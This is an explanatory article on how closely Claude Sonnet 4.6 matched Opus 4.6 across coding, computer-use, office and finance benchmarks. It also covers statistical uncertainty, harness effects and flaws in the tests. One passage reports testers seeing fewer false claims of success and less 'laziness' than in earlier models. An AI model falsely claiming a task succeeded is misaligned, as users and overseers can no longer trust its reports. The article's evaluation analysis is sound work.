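# Claude Sonnet 4.6: how close it came to Opus 4.6, and what it cost

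## What did Anthropic release in February 2026, and what did it claim?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a large language model that the American company Anthropic released on 17 February 2026. It replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the same price. Twelve days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, a larger, more expensive model that was the most powerful it sold at the time. Anthropic said customers could now use Sonnet 4.6 for work, including office work, that had previously needed an Opus model.

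In February 2026, Anthropic sold its Claude models in three lines, which differed in size and price. 9to5Mac describes Sonnet as the medium-sized model between the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus. (Anthropic has since added Fable, a line priced above Opus.) The number after the name marks the generation. Anthropic does not release a new generation of every line on the same day, so a new Sonnet may compete with both the current Opus and the one that customers had been using until recently.

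Anthropic's *Release notes* list Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February 2026. Anthropic made Sonnet 4.6 the default on Claude's Free and Pro plans from the first day. Sonnet 5 became the default on 30 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026), and Sonnet 5.5 followed on 28 September. Sonnet 4.6 still runs, but Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* now labels it a legacy model. Sonnet 4.5 no longer runs on Anthropic's own platform, where Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gave its retirement date as 30 November 2026.

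### Tokens, thinking and effort

Claude models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Anthropic estimates that a token is about 3.5 English characters, so a 3,000-character page is about 860 tokens. Developers pay one rate for the tokens they send (input) and a higher rate for the tokens the model writes (output). Sonnet 4.6's list price is $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, usually written as $3/$15. Opus 4.6's is $5/$25. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens it uses.

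Before it replies, a model can write out its reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking and bills as output even though it isn't part of the answer. Anthropic introduced "adaptive" thinking, in which the model determines when a problem needs it, with Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 has it too.

Developers can also adjust how much work a model does with the effort setting, which was introduced with Opus 4.5 and has four levels on both 4.6 models (low, medium, high and max). According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the setting affects every token of a response, including thinking and tool calls. At low effort, a model may skip thinking on an easy problem and make fewer tool calls. At max, there is no constraint on how many tokens it uses. The levels are not token budgets, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 may produce different amounts of text at "high".

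Much of the work at issue is for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The software that supplies the tools and instructions is called the harness; Claude Code, Anthropic's product for programmers, is one example. Everything the agent needs, from the original request to the results of its last command, must fit in its context window, the most text it can take into account at once. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 both accepted 200,000 tokens by default and up to a million in beta.

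### What Anthropic claimed

Three claims in the announcement of Sonnet 4.6 are easy to run together, and they differ a good deal in strength.

Anthropic's least surprising claim was that Sonnet 4.6 is much better than Sonnet 4.5. It called the model a full upgrade in coding, computer use, long-context reasoning, planning, knowledge work and design. In early testing in Claude Code, users preferred it to Sonnet 4.5 roughly 70% of the time. They found that it read existing code more effectively before changing it and merged shared logic where the older model would duplicate it. Anthropic also wrote that the model had improved on benchmarks "across the board", which is very nearly true. The comparison in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document on abilities and safety tests published with the release, shows Sonnet 4.6 trailing Sonnet 4.5 by 0.2 points or less on a customer-service test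 and a multilingual knowledge test.

Anthropic also claimed that users often prefer Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.5, its best model of the previous November, with a preference rate of 59%, again in its own early testing in Claude Code. This claim is more striking because Sonnet 4.6 is the cheaper model, but it is a claim about preference. Testers rated Sonnet 4.6 as less prone to overengineering and "laziness" and better at following instructions, and they reported fewer false claims of success. These are good reasons to prefer a model for daily work, but they could hold even if Opus 4.5 could solve harder problems.

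The release's appeal came from the claim that Sonnet 4.6 "approaches Opus-level intelligence" at a more practical price. Anthropic did not specify a version of Opus there or in the companion sentence about "performance that would have previously required reaching for an Opus-class model". The announcement came on 17 February, twelve days after Opus 4.6 went on sale, so "previously" could refer to those twelve days or to the months before, when the Opus model in question was Opus 4.5. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) took the more modest reading, that Anthropic was claiming performance similar to that of November's Opus 4.5.

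The choice of which Opus model to compare against matters more on some tasks than others. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored within a tenth of a point of each other, so a Sonnet model close to one was close to both. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, Opus 4.6 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.5, so a model could easily beat Opus 4.5 and still fall well short of Opus 4.6. The 59% preference for Sonnet 4.6 over Opus 4.5 is therefore weak evidence of how close it came to Opus 4.6, the comparison that mattered to a customer choosing between the two models on sale.

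Anthropic qualified its comparison with Opus 4.6, which it said "remains the strongest option for tasks that demand the deepest reasoning". Its examples were refactoring a codebase (reorganizing code without changing what it does), coordinating several agents, and problems where the answer must be exactly right. Refactoring is ordinary work for a software team, and plenty of legal or financial work has to be exactly right.

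The system card is blunter. Anthropic wrote there that Sonnet 4.6 "approached or matched" Opus 4.6 in several evaluations, but that its performance was "generally below" the larger model's. Anthropic wrote the announcement to win customers, whereas in the system card it had to decide which safeguards the model needed. A model that did not go beyond Opus 4.6 could go through a shorter assessment, so Anthropic had some reason to stress closeness in the announcement and distance in the system card. Both descriptions can be accurate, and only the individual tests can show how close the two models were.

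### How to read the scores

Most of the published comparison rests on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic ran most of these itself, which is useful to know when interpreting a gap between two scores. Among the exceptions, the ARC Prize Foundation ran the ARC puzzles, the firm Artificial Analysis ran a test of professional work, and the firm Vals AI ran a test on company filings.

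In-house testing is less of a worry when one company made both models, because Anthropic could run Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with the same harness on the same machines. Differences in setup can change scores. In a footnote to *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic said it had improved its hosting environment to reduce infrastructure failures, which raised the scores of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 above the values their own developers had reported. Anthropic did have an interest in showing that Sonnet was close to Opus, so outside tests deserve extra weight where they exist.

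Many test questions are also available online, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Anthropic acknowledged this risk for its own results. Such exposure may not help both models equally, because Sonnet 4.6 has reliable knowledge up to August 2025, three months later than Opus 4.6, according to Willison.

Unless otherwise noted, the scores in the system card's main table come from runs at max effort. That is above both Sonnet 4.6's default setting, high, and the medium setting Anthropic recommends for most applications. Max effort doesn't always produce the best score. On ARC-AGI-2, Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better at high effort than at max. On MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools, Opus 4.6 scored lower than Sonnet 4.6 when both ran at max, but at high effort Opus 4.6 scored higher than both of those scores.

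For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, Anthropic left the effort level unset and described this as max effort. According to the developer documentation, however, an unset level means high effort, so it is unclear which level the run used.

The same model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Agents' results vary especially widely because a mistake in an early step can spoil the later ones. Testers therefore run each task several times and average the results. Anthropic usually ran each task ten times. For SWE-bench Verified, the system card gives the number of runs as 25 in a note to the table but ten in the text.

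Averaging over runs deals with the luck of the run. It does not deal with the luck of the questions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified stand in for a much larger body of programming work, and a different 500 of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. Statisticians measure this uncertainty with the standard error, the typical distance between a score on a sample and the score on everything the sample represents. For a share *p* of *n* tasks solved, it is

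√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A common rule of thumb is to allow two standard errors either way, which gives a range of about 76% to 84%.

The standard error of 1.8 points comes entirely from the choice of tasks only if the model always solves or always fails any given task. Suppose instead that it always solves 75% of the tasks, never solves 15%, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 10%. Its average is still 80%. Running the test a thousand times would remove the noise from the even-chance tasks, but the standard error would fall only to about 1.6 points. Reducing it much further would require more tasks.

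The table applies the formula to five of the tests in the system card. The last column uses an assumed score of 80% for every test, so only the number of tasks varies.

| Test | Tasks | Runs per task | Setting for Sonnet 4.6 | Standard error at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known security flaws) | 1,507 | 1 | No thinking, default effort | 1.0 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 500 | 10 or 25 | Thinking, max effort | 1.8 points |
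| OpenRCA (tracing the cause of software failures) | 335 | 3 | Thinking, high and max effort | 2.2 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 198 | 10 | Thinking, max effort | 2.8 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 89 | 5 | No thinking, effort unset | 4.2 points |

The uncertainty in the preference figures also depends on the number of comparisons, which Anthropic did not give. If the 59% preference for Sonnet 4.6 over Opus 4.5 came from 100 comparisons, it would be within two standard errors of an even split, but with 1,000 it would be far outside that range.

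A comparison between two models is more precise than these numbers suggest, provided both models attempt the same tasks. If two models each solve about 80% of 500 tasks, and they work on separate sets, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.5 points. On a shared set it is smaller, because an unusually hard batch of tasks lowers both scores. Its size then depends on how often one model succeeds where the other fails. If that happens on 10% of the tasks, the standard error is about 1.4 points. Calculating the figure for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 would require task-by-task results, and the published table has only averages. Still, on a test of this size, chance could explain a one-point gap but not a ten-point gap.

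## How close was it to Opus 4.6 at coding and using software?

The table below has six scores for coding and using software, all from Anthropic's system card. Sonnet 4.6 scored within 1.5 points of Opus 4.6 on four of them, higher on MCP-Atlas, and 6.3 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 79.6% | 80.8% | 80.9% | 77.2% |
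| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 59.1% | 65.4% | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 72.5% | 72.7% | 66.3% | 61.4% |
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 61.3% | 59.5% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| τ²-bench, Retail (customer service) | 91.7% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 86.2% |
| τ²-bench, Telecom (technical support) | 97.9% | 99.3% | 98.2% | 98.0% |

None of the six gaps between the two 4.6 models is clearly larger than sampling error, including the one on Terminal-Bench. By contrast, Sonnet 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 by 17.5 points on MCP-Atlas and 11.1 on OSWorld-Verified, far more than the choice of tasks could explain. Opus 4.6's most convincing lead in this kind of work is on OpenRCA, which Anthropic reported separately and which tests tracing software failures to their causes.

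### Repairing software

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects and that programmers later fixed. The model receives the original report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. The changed code is then run against two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the change hasn't broken something else. The model gets no credit for a problem if any test fails. Most of the problems would take a human engineer less than an hour, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

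Opus 4.6's lead of 1.2 points is six problems out of 500, a gap that could easily arise by chance between two equally good models. Even Sonnet 4.6's 2.4-point lead over Sonnet 4.5 could be due to chance. When Anthropic prompted Sonnet 4.6 to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests first, its score rose to 80.2%. Opus 4.6 reached 81.42% with a modified prompt, according to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, so the gap stayed at 1.2 points.

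Epoch AI found a wider gap, with Sonnet 4.6 at 75% and Opus 4.6 at 79%. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the model works in a simple loop with a command line and file-editing tools, without network access, on 484 of the 500 problems. The 16 omitted problems explain almost none of the wider gap, since Epoch calculates that leaving them out would move GPT-5 Mini's score on a similar test from 59.9% to 59.8%. A change in Epoch's harness is also an unlikely explanation. Epoch overhauled it on 12 February 2026, a week after Opus 4.6 was released and five days before Sonnet 4.6 was, but re-ran key models at the time, so both scores most likely come from the new version.

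Hardware has a small effect on this test. Anthropic's engineering post *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on 227 SWE-bench problems rose by 1.54 points when agents had up to five times the usual memory. That is less than Epoch's four-point gap but more than the 1.2-point gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own table.

The remaining explanations for the gap are the harness, the effort setting and luck. Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.6 at max effort and averaged at least ten runs, whereas Epoch's listing gives no effort setting for either model. A lower setting would produce a gap like Epoch's if Sonnet 4.6 depends on max effort more than Opus 4.6 does, but two scores can't establish that. Luck alone could account for a good deal of the gap if Epoch ran each problem only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench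 Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked.

A more serious difficulty is the test itself. On 23 February 2026, six days after Sonnet 4.6 came out, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. For one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct fix that gives the function any other name fails.

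Those faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The highest score Epoch lists for any model, including later releases, is 83%. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 both scored within a few points of that in Anthropic's runs, so a better model had little room to score higher.

A model can exceed this limit if it remembers the answers to faulty problems. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. It then used GPT-5 to question three models about the test, for up to 15 turns per problem, to see what they remembered. Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to the astronomy package Astropy and quoted a comment from the code word for word. OpenAI did not test Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, but Anthropic released both within three months of Opus 4.5, and at least one of them had probably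 seen some of the problems.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to play down SWE-bench Verified, since a Claude model led on it. But OpenAI had assembled the test itself, and its own models showed the same signs of memorization. Epoch now labels the test "Flawed". In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the test's projects reviewed AI-written fixes, including some by Sonnet 4.5. They would have rejected many that had passed the tests. The study included neither 4.6 model, so it doesn't show which of the two wrote more acceptable code.

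SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of jobs under an hour, so its results suggest only that Sonnet 4.6 could handle short, well-described repairs about as well as Opus 4.6. Anthropic still recommended Opus for refactoring a codebase, and the test contains little work on that scale.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Anthropic did not include SWE-bench Pro in the comparison it published with Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did run SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 problems in nine languages. Sonnet 4.6 scored 75.9%, but the system card has no Opus 4.6 score beside it.

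### Working at a command line

A Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, an isolated computing environment and a script that tests the result. In an example from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the agent has to train a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The model must be smaller than 150 MB and reach at least 0.62 accuracy on reviews held back for the test. The agent has a time limit and gets credit only if it passes every check.

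Opus 4.6's lead of 6.3 points amounts to only five or six of the 89 tasks. If exactly one of the two models succeeded on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.7 points, and the lead would be well within two standard errors.

The settings are also unclear. Anthropic labeled Sonnet 4.6's score "default thinking" in its main table, but said in the text that the model had no thinking budget. It did not say there whether Opus 4.6 had one. Thinking might not have closed the gap. In Vals AI's runs, Opus 4.5 scored 58.4% without thinking and 53.9% with it, possibly because thinking takes time and the test has time limits.

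Outside testers disagreed on which model was better. Vals AI tested both models with Terminus 2, the harness Anthropic had used. Artificial Analysis ran both on a terminal test it chose itself, with adaptive thinking at max effort. Epoch AI took its scores from the public leaderboard.

| Source | What the scores come from | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminus 2 harness, five runs | 59.1% | 65.4% |
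| Vals AI | Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminus 2 harness | 59.6% | 58.4% |
| Epoch AI | Terminal-Bench 2.0, best leaderboard entry for each model | 53% | 80% |
| Artificial Analysis | Its own terminal test | 53% | 46% |

Epoch's 27-point gap is the easiest to explain. Leaderboard entries pair a model with a harness, and Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* says that its model pages list only the best pairing for each model. Opus 4.6's score varies by almost 22 points depending on the harness. In Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a copy of the leaderboard, it scores 79.8% with ForgeCode, 69.9% with Droid and 66.9% with Crux. With Anthropic's own Claude Code it scores 58.0%, according to qepo17.pages.dev's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a blogger's copy from April.

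Of Codesota's top 20 entries, seven name Opus 4.6 and none name Sonnet 4.6. When many teams build harnesses around one model and few build them around another, the first model's best result will usually be higher even if the two are equally good. Epoch's two scores accurately reflect the leaderboard, but they are close to useless for choosing between Sonnet and Opus.

The blogger concluded that Anthropic ships one of the weakest harnesses for its own model. But part of the shortfall came from faults in the benchmark. Terminal-Bench 2.1 (2026), released in May, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine relied on outside software or data that had since changed. Eight allowed too few resources for at least one valid approach. In others, the instructions did not match the tests. One task, for example, asked for a PostgreSQL database query, but its tests expected Spark SQL. Among the pairings of harness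 and model that were re-run, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1%. Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet and Opus dates from February and used the unrepaired version.

Vals AI's result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's, because both tests used the same tasks and harness. In Vals AI's test, Sonnet 4.6 solved 53 tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 52. Sonnet's score was nearly the same as in Anthropic's test, but Opus's was seven points lower.

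Hardware can cause a difference of that size. When Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six sets of limits on memory and processing power, the model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Strict limits shut down some programs for brief spikes in memory use, while loose ones let the agent install large packages and try methods that needed more resources. Anthropic compared Sonnet and Opus with a ceiling of three times the specified resources, and it reports no significant gain over strict limits at that setting. Vals AI followed the benchmark makers' approach and used a remote service called Daytona. Anthropic describes the makers' service as fairly lenient about memory, so tight limits are an unlikely reason for Opus 4.6's lower score.

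The time limit and luck are more likely explanations. Opus 4.6 averaged almost 15 minutes per task in Vals AI's tests and Sonnet 4.6 just over ten, so the time limit may have cut off more of Opus's attempts. The scores are also exact fractions of 89, which suggests that Vals AI ran each task once. Anthropic averaged five runs, so luck would have affected its scores less.

The hardware limits a tester chooses can also favor one model's approach over another's, even when both models face the same limits. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must fit a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which under tight limits uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others avoid the problem by writing the mathematics from scratch.

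The Artificial Analysis figures come from a different test. The firm called it simply TerminalBench in February, but it was probably the test that *Terminal-Bench Hard Benchmark* describes, which Artificial Analysis lists separately from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.0. Sonnet 4.6 scored 53%, seven points ahead of Opus 4.6. Sonnet's score on Epoch's page is also 53%, but this is a coincidence. The comparison has an advantage over Anthropic's because both models are known to have run with the same thinking mode and effort setting.

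Of the three testers who ran both models themselves, Anthropic found Opus 4.6 ahead by six points, while the other two found Sonnet 4.6 ahead, one by one point and the other by seven. On this evidence, the two models were about level at command-line work.

### Operating a computer and its tools

OSWorld-Verified is the strongest evidence for Anthropic's claim that the two models are close. The model sees the screen of a simulated computer and uses a virtual mouse and keyboard to do tasks in ordinary programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. These tasks include editing a document, finding something on the web and organizing files, and each allows at most 100 actions. Anthropic counted only first attempts and averaged five runs.

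The test has hundreds of tasks, so a gap of 0.2 points is about one task at most. Sonnet 4.6 also beat November's Opus 4.5 by 6.2 points, so matching that older model would not have brought it close to Opus 4.6 on this test, though it would have on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic said the model still lags behind the most skilled humans at using computers.

Results were similar for work inside a web browser. In WebArena, agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites, including online shops and content-management systems. Opus 4.6 scored 68.0%, Sonnet 4.6 65.6%, Opus 4.5 65.3% and Sonnet 4.5 58.5%. Anthropic also ran WebArena-Verified, a version in which researchers had rechecked every task and reference answer and removed scoring rules that rejected answers over their exact wording. Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on the full set of that version, so Opus 4.6's lead on the original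 is not reliable.

MCP-Atlas tests whether a model can use other programs through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data, instead of through the screen. The model has to find the right tools, call them correctly, recover from errors and combine the results into an accurate answer, often across several servers.

Opus 4.6 trails Sonnet 4.6 by 1.8 points at max effort, but its 62.7% at high effort is 1.4 points above Sonnet's published score. Changing the effort setting moved Opus's score by 3.2 points, which is more than the gap between the two models in either comparison. Anthropic gave no high-effort score for Sonnet 4.6, so the system card doesn't show which model would do better if both ran at that level. Most customers would have cared about that comparison, since high is the default for both models. Opus 4.5 scored 62.3%, so it seems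 sensible to treat all three models as tied.

τ²-bench, from the company Sierra, simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up and makes changes through a company's systems, and has to follow that company's written policies. In the retail part it deals with orders and returns; in the telecom part it guides the customer through fixing a technical problem. Anthropic left out a third part, on airlines, because of loopholes in the policies that the agent is supposed to follow.

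The telecom scores are nearly useless for comparing the models. All four Claude models scored between 97.9% and 99.3%, and the test doesn't separate even Sonnet 4.6 from Sonnet 4.5. The retail part separates them a little better. Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.5 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 and 0.2 points lower than Opus 4.6.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

OpenRCA contains 335 software failures from the systems of a telecom company, a bank and an online marketplace. The agent has to search records of those systems' activity, which total 68.5 GB, and work out which component failed, when and why. Sonnet 4.6 scored 27.9% at high effort and 26.4% at max. Opus 4.6 scored 34.9% at its default effort, which is also high, so the settings are reasonably comparable.

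The seven-point gap on OpenRCA is about 23 cases. That would be roughly two standard errors if the models had worked on separate sets of cases, and it is probably more because they worked on the same ones. The gap is better evidence of a real difference than the 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench because OpenRCA has almost four times as many tasks.

On OpenRCA, Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.9%, more than double Sonnet 4.5's 12.9% and level with Opus 4.5. It fell short of Opus 4.6, which still failed about two cases in three, and more effort did not help Sonnet close the gap. The result fits Anthropic's advice to keep Opus for the deepest reasoning. Anthropic cautioned that the test is a simplified stand-in for real diagnosis, because it contains few failures that spread through long chains of connected services.

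### What programmers preferred

Anthropic's early testers in Claude Code preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5 about 70% of the time and to Opus 4.5 59% of the time. They also found it less frustrating over long sessions than earlier models. These reports add some information to the benchmarks above, which don't measure how pleasant a model's code is to work with or how frustrating the model is to use over a long session.

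Anthropic did not say how many people took part, how it chose them, what work they used the models for or which effort settings they used. It also did not explain whether a "preference" referred to a single answer or a whole session. Most importantly, it did not say whether the testers knew which model they were using. People who know they have early access to a new model may be inclined to like it.

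Anthropic did not say how often users preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.6. Estimating that from the 59% who preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.5 would require knowing how often similar users preferred Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.5. If that figure were also 59%, the two 4.6 models would be roughly level. If it were 70%, Sonnet 4.6 would win only about 38% of comparisons with Opus 4.6, on the usual assumption that the odds multiply from one pairing to the next.

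## Could it do the office work that had needed an Opus model?

Sonnet 4.6 could mostly take over office work from Opus. On GDPval-AA, an outside test of professional work, it did about as well as Opus 4.6 and far better than Opus 4.5. It also came close to Opus 4.6 on a later test of healthcare paperwork, but trailed it on Anthropic's own finance test. But neither model could reliably finish such work alone.

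Anthropic claimed Opus-class performance on "real-world, economically valuable office tasks" without naming a test, but it describes GDPval-AA in nearly the same words in the system card, so the claim probably rests on that result. Anthropic had also just been promoting Opus for office work, upgrading Claude in Excel and releasing a preview of Claude in PowerPoint alongside Opus 4.6.

### How GDPval-AA works

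The tasks come from GDPval, a collection that OpenAI released in September 2025. OpenAI chose 44 well-paid occupations that people do mostly on a computer, all from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on real requests and finished work. The full collection has 1,320 tasks. GDPval-AA uses a smaller set of 220, five for each occupation.

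In one task, the audio technician of a touring band needs a stage plot to send to each venue. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces the whole brief, which describes what five musicians play, sing into and want to hear. The model has to produce a one-page PDF with icons showing where the amplifiers, microphones and monitors go on stage. Numbered lists of inputs and outputs go above the drawing, with the floor monitors numbered counterclockwise from stage right. A good answer requires some knowledge of live sound, careful tracking of details and a drawing that a stranger can read.

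The model works as an agent in Stirrup, Artificial Analysis's own harness, with a command line and web access. It can open any reference files that come with the task, write code to build a spreadsheet or a slide, and look at an image of the result before submitting it. In February 2026 it had at most 100 turns per task, where a turn is one message and its tool calls.

Artificial Analysis then pairs the files from two models that did the same task, and a judge decides which are better or calls a tie, without knowing which model made which files. The judge was another AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. This is a large change from OpenAI's original method, in which human experts compared a model's work with a professional's. In the February version of GDPval-AA, models competed only with each other, so a high rating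 meant that a model did better work than its rivals, not that its work was as good as a professional's.

AI judges may favor work from their own family of models. That isn't much of a concern here, since the judge was Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet and Opus are both Claude models. Gemini 3 Pro didn't especially favor its own work either. Its rating of 1201 as a competitor implies that it would lose to Sonnet 4.6 about 92% of the time.

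It is harder to know whether an AI judge weighs an attractive layout against a wrong number the way an employer would. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) shows several models' attempts at a video production schedule. Opus 4.6 made a professional-looking, color-coded schedule, while GPT-5.2 made a plain table that left part of the page empty. Opus 4.6 also looked at images of its own work more often than Opus 4.5 did. If Gemini 3 Pro gave too much credit for appearance, part of the newer Claude models' lead over older ones could come from better formatting. This problem probably affects the comparison between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 less.

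### What the ratings mean

Artificial Analysis turns the results of these comparisons into Elo ratings, which were invented for chess players. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. Sonnet 4.6 leads Opus 4.5 by 217 points, so its expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−217/400)), or about 78%. The table gives the same calculation for the other two Claude models, using the ratings in the system card.

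| Model | GDPval-AA rating | Sonnet 4.6's lead | Sonnet 4.6's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1633 | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 1606 | 27 | 54% |
| Opus 4.5 | 1416 | 217 | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1276 | 357 | 89% |

Sonnet 4.6 took first place on the leaderboard, but its 27-point lead over Opus 4.6 is too small to mean much. Artificial Analysis noted that Sonnet's rating was within Opus's 95% confidence interval, the range of ratings reasonably consistent with the results. That interval must therefore have extended at least 27 points above Opus's rating of 1606, and Sonnet's own rating was uncertain too. If both intervals extended 27 points either way and the two errors were independent, the true gap could be anything from 11 points in Opus's favor to 65 in Sonnet's, which would put Sonnet's expected win rate against Opus between 48% and 59%.

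The ratings also moved over time. Before Opus 4.6 came out, Artificial Analysis rated GPT-5.2 at 1428 and Opus 4.5 at 1399. By the time Sonnet 4.6 was on sale, they were at 1462 and 1416, so the gap between them had grown by 17 points, from 29 to 46. A lead of 27 points isn't much larger than that change.

So GDPval-AA supports parity with Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6's lead over Opus 4.5 was 217 points, far more than sampling error or drift could explain. If Anthropic's claim is read modestly, as a comparison with Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 did more than match the older model. In Claude Code, programmers' 59% preference for Sonnet 4.6 over Opus 4.5 would correspond to a lead of only about 63 points. The two figures come from different work and different judges, but they suggest that the improvement over Opus 4.5 was bigger in documents and spreadsheets than in code.

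Artificial Analysis tested both 4.6 models before their release, in cooperation with Anthropic, and the ratings above come from runs at max effort. Most customers would have used a lower setting, where the two models might not have performed equally well. Sonnet 4.6 also used so many more tokens than Opus 4.6 on this test that its run cost slightly more.

### Financial work

Finance gave a less even picture. In Finance Agent, a test from Vals AI, a model answers questions about public companies by searching their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Vals AI ran the test itself and got these scores, which Anthropic printed in the system card:

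| Model and setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, max thinking | 63.30% |
| Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 61.40% |
| Opus 4.6, setting not stated | 60.05% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.53% |

Anthropic correctly called Sonnet's 63.3% state of the art, but the score is weaker as evidence that Sonnet was better than Opus at this work. If Vals AI ran Opus 4.6 at its default effort setting, high, the fair comparison is with Sonnet's 61.4% at that setting, and the lead shrinks from 3.25 points to 1.35.

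Even the larger lead, 3.25 points, could be due to chance. If one model was right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, the test would need about 750 questions for that lead to reach two standard errors, and Anthropic did not say how many it had. Still, the result makes it unlikely that Sonnet 4.6 was much worse than Opus 4.6 at looking things up in filings.

Anthropic built a second test, Real-World Finance, to cover more of an analyst's job than looking up figures. The test has about 50 difficult tasks from investment banking, private equity, hedge funds and corporate finance. About 80% of them call for a spreadsheet, such as a model of a leveraged buyout or a merger. Another 13% call for slides, such as a pitch deck, and the rest for Word documents. Anthropic graded the results against written criteria and preferences covering accuracy, completeness, financial knowledge and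 presentation.

Opus 4.6 came first in this test, and Sonnet 4.6 came behind it but ahead of Opus 4.5, the same order as in Anthropic's modest claim. The result went against Anthropic's interest, at least in the narrow sense that the company reported it in the same week it was telling customers that Sonnet could do Opus's office work.

The test is small, however. Only six or seven tasks involve slides and three or four involve Word documents, far too few to compare the models on either. With 50 tasks marked right or wrong, a score of 80% would have a standard error of 5.7 points. Partial credit probably makes the actual error smaller, but a modest lead could still be luck.

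Anthropic acknowledged other limits. Nobody outside the company had validated the test, and it leaves out accounting, treasury work and regulatory compliance. Each model also had a single pass at each task, whereas most analysts go back and forth with the model, correcting its work. Those corrections might bring Sonnet's draft up to the level of Opus's, or Opus might make better use of them. Anthropic also warned that the files might not be ready for use until a person had reviewed them.

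Opus 4.6 also ended with more money than Sonnet 4.6 in Vending-Bench 2, a simulated year of running a vending-machine business.

### What customers reported

Anthropic's announcement includes statements from customers who had early access, several of them about office work. In the most relevant one, a customer reports that Sonnet 4.6 "matches Opus 4.6 performance" on OfficeQA, a test of finding facts in business documents, including charts, tables and PDFs, and reasoning from them. ITPro's *Anthropic promises ‘Opus-level’ reasoning with new Claude Sonnet 4.6 model* attributes the statement to the chief technology officer for neural networks at Databricks, which sells data and AI software.

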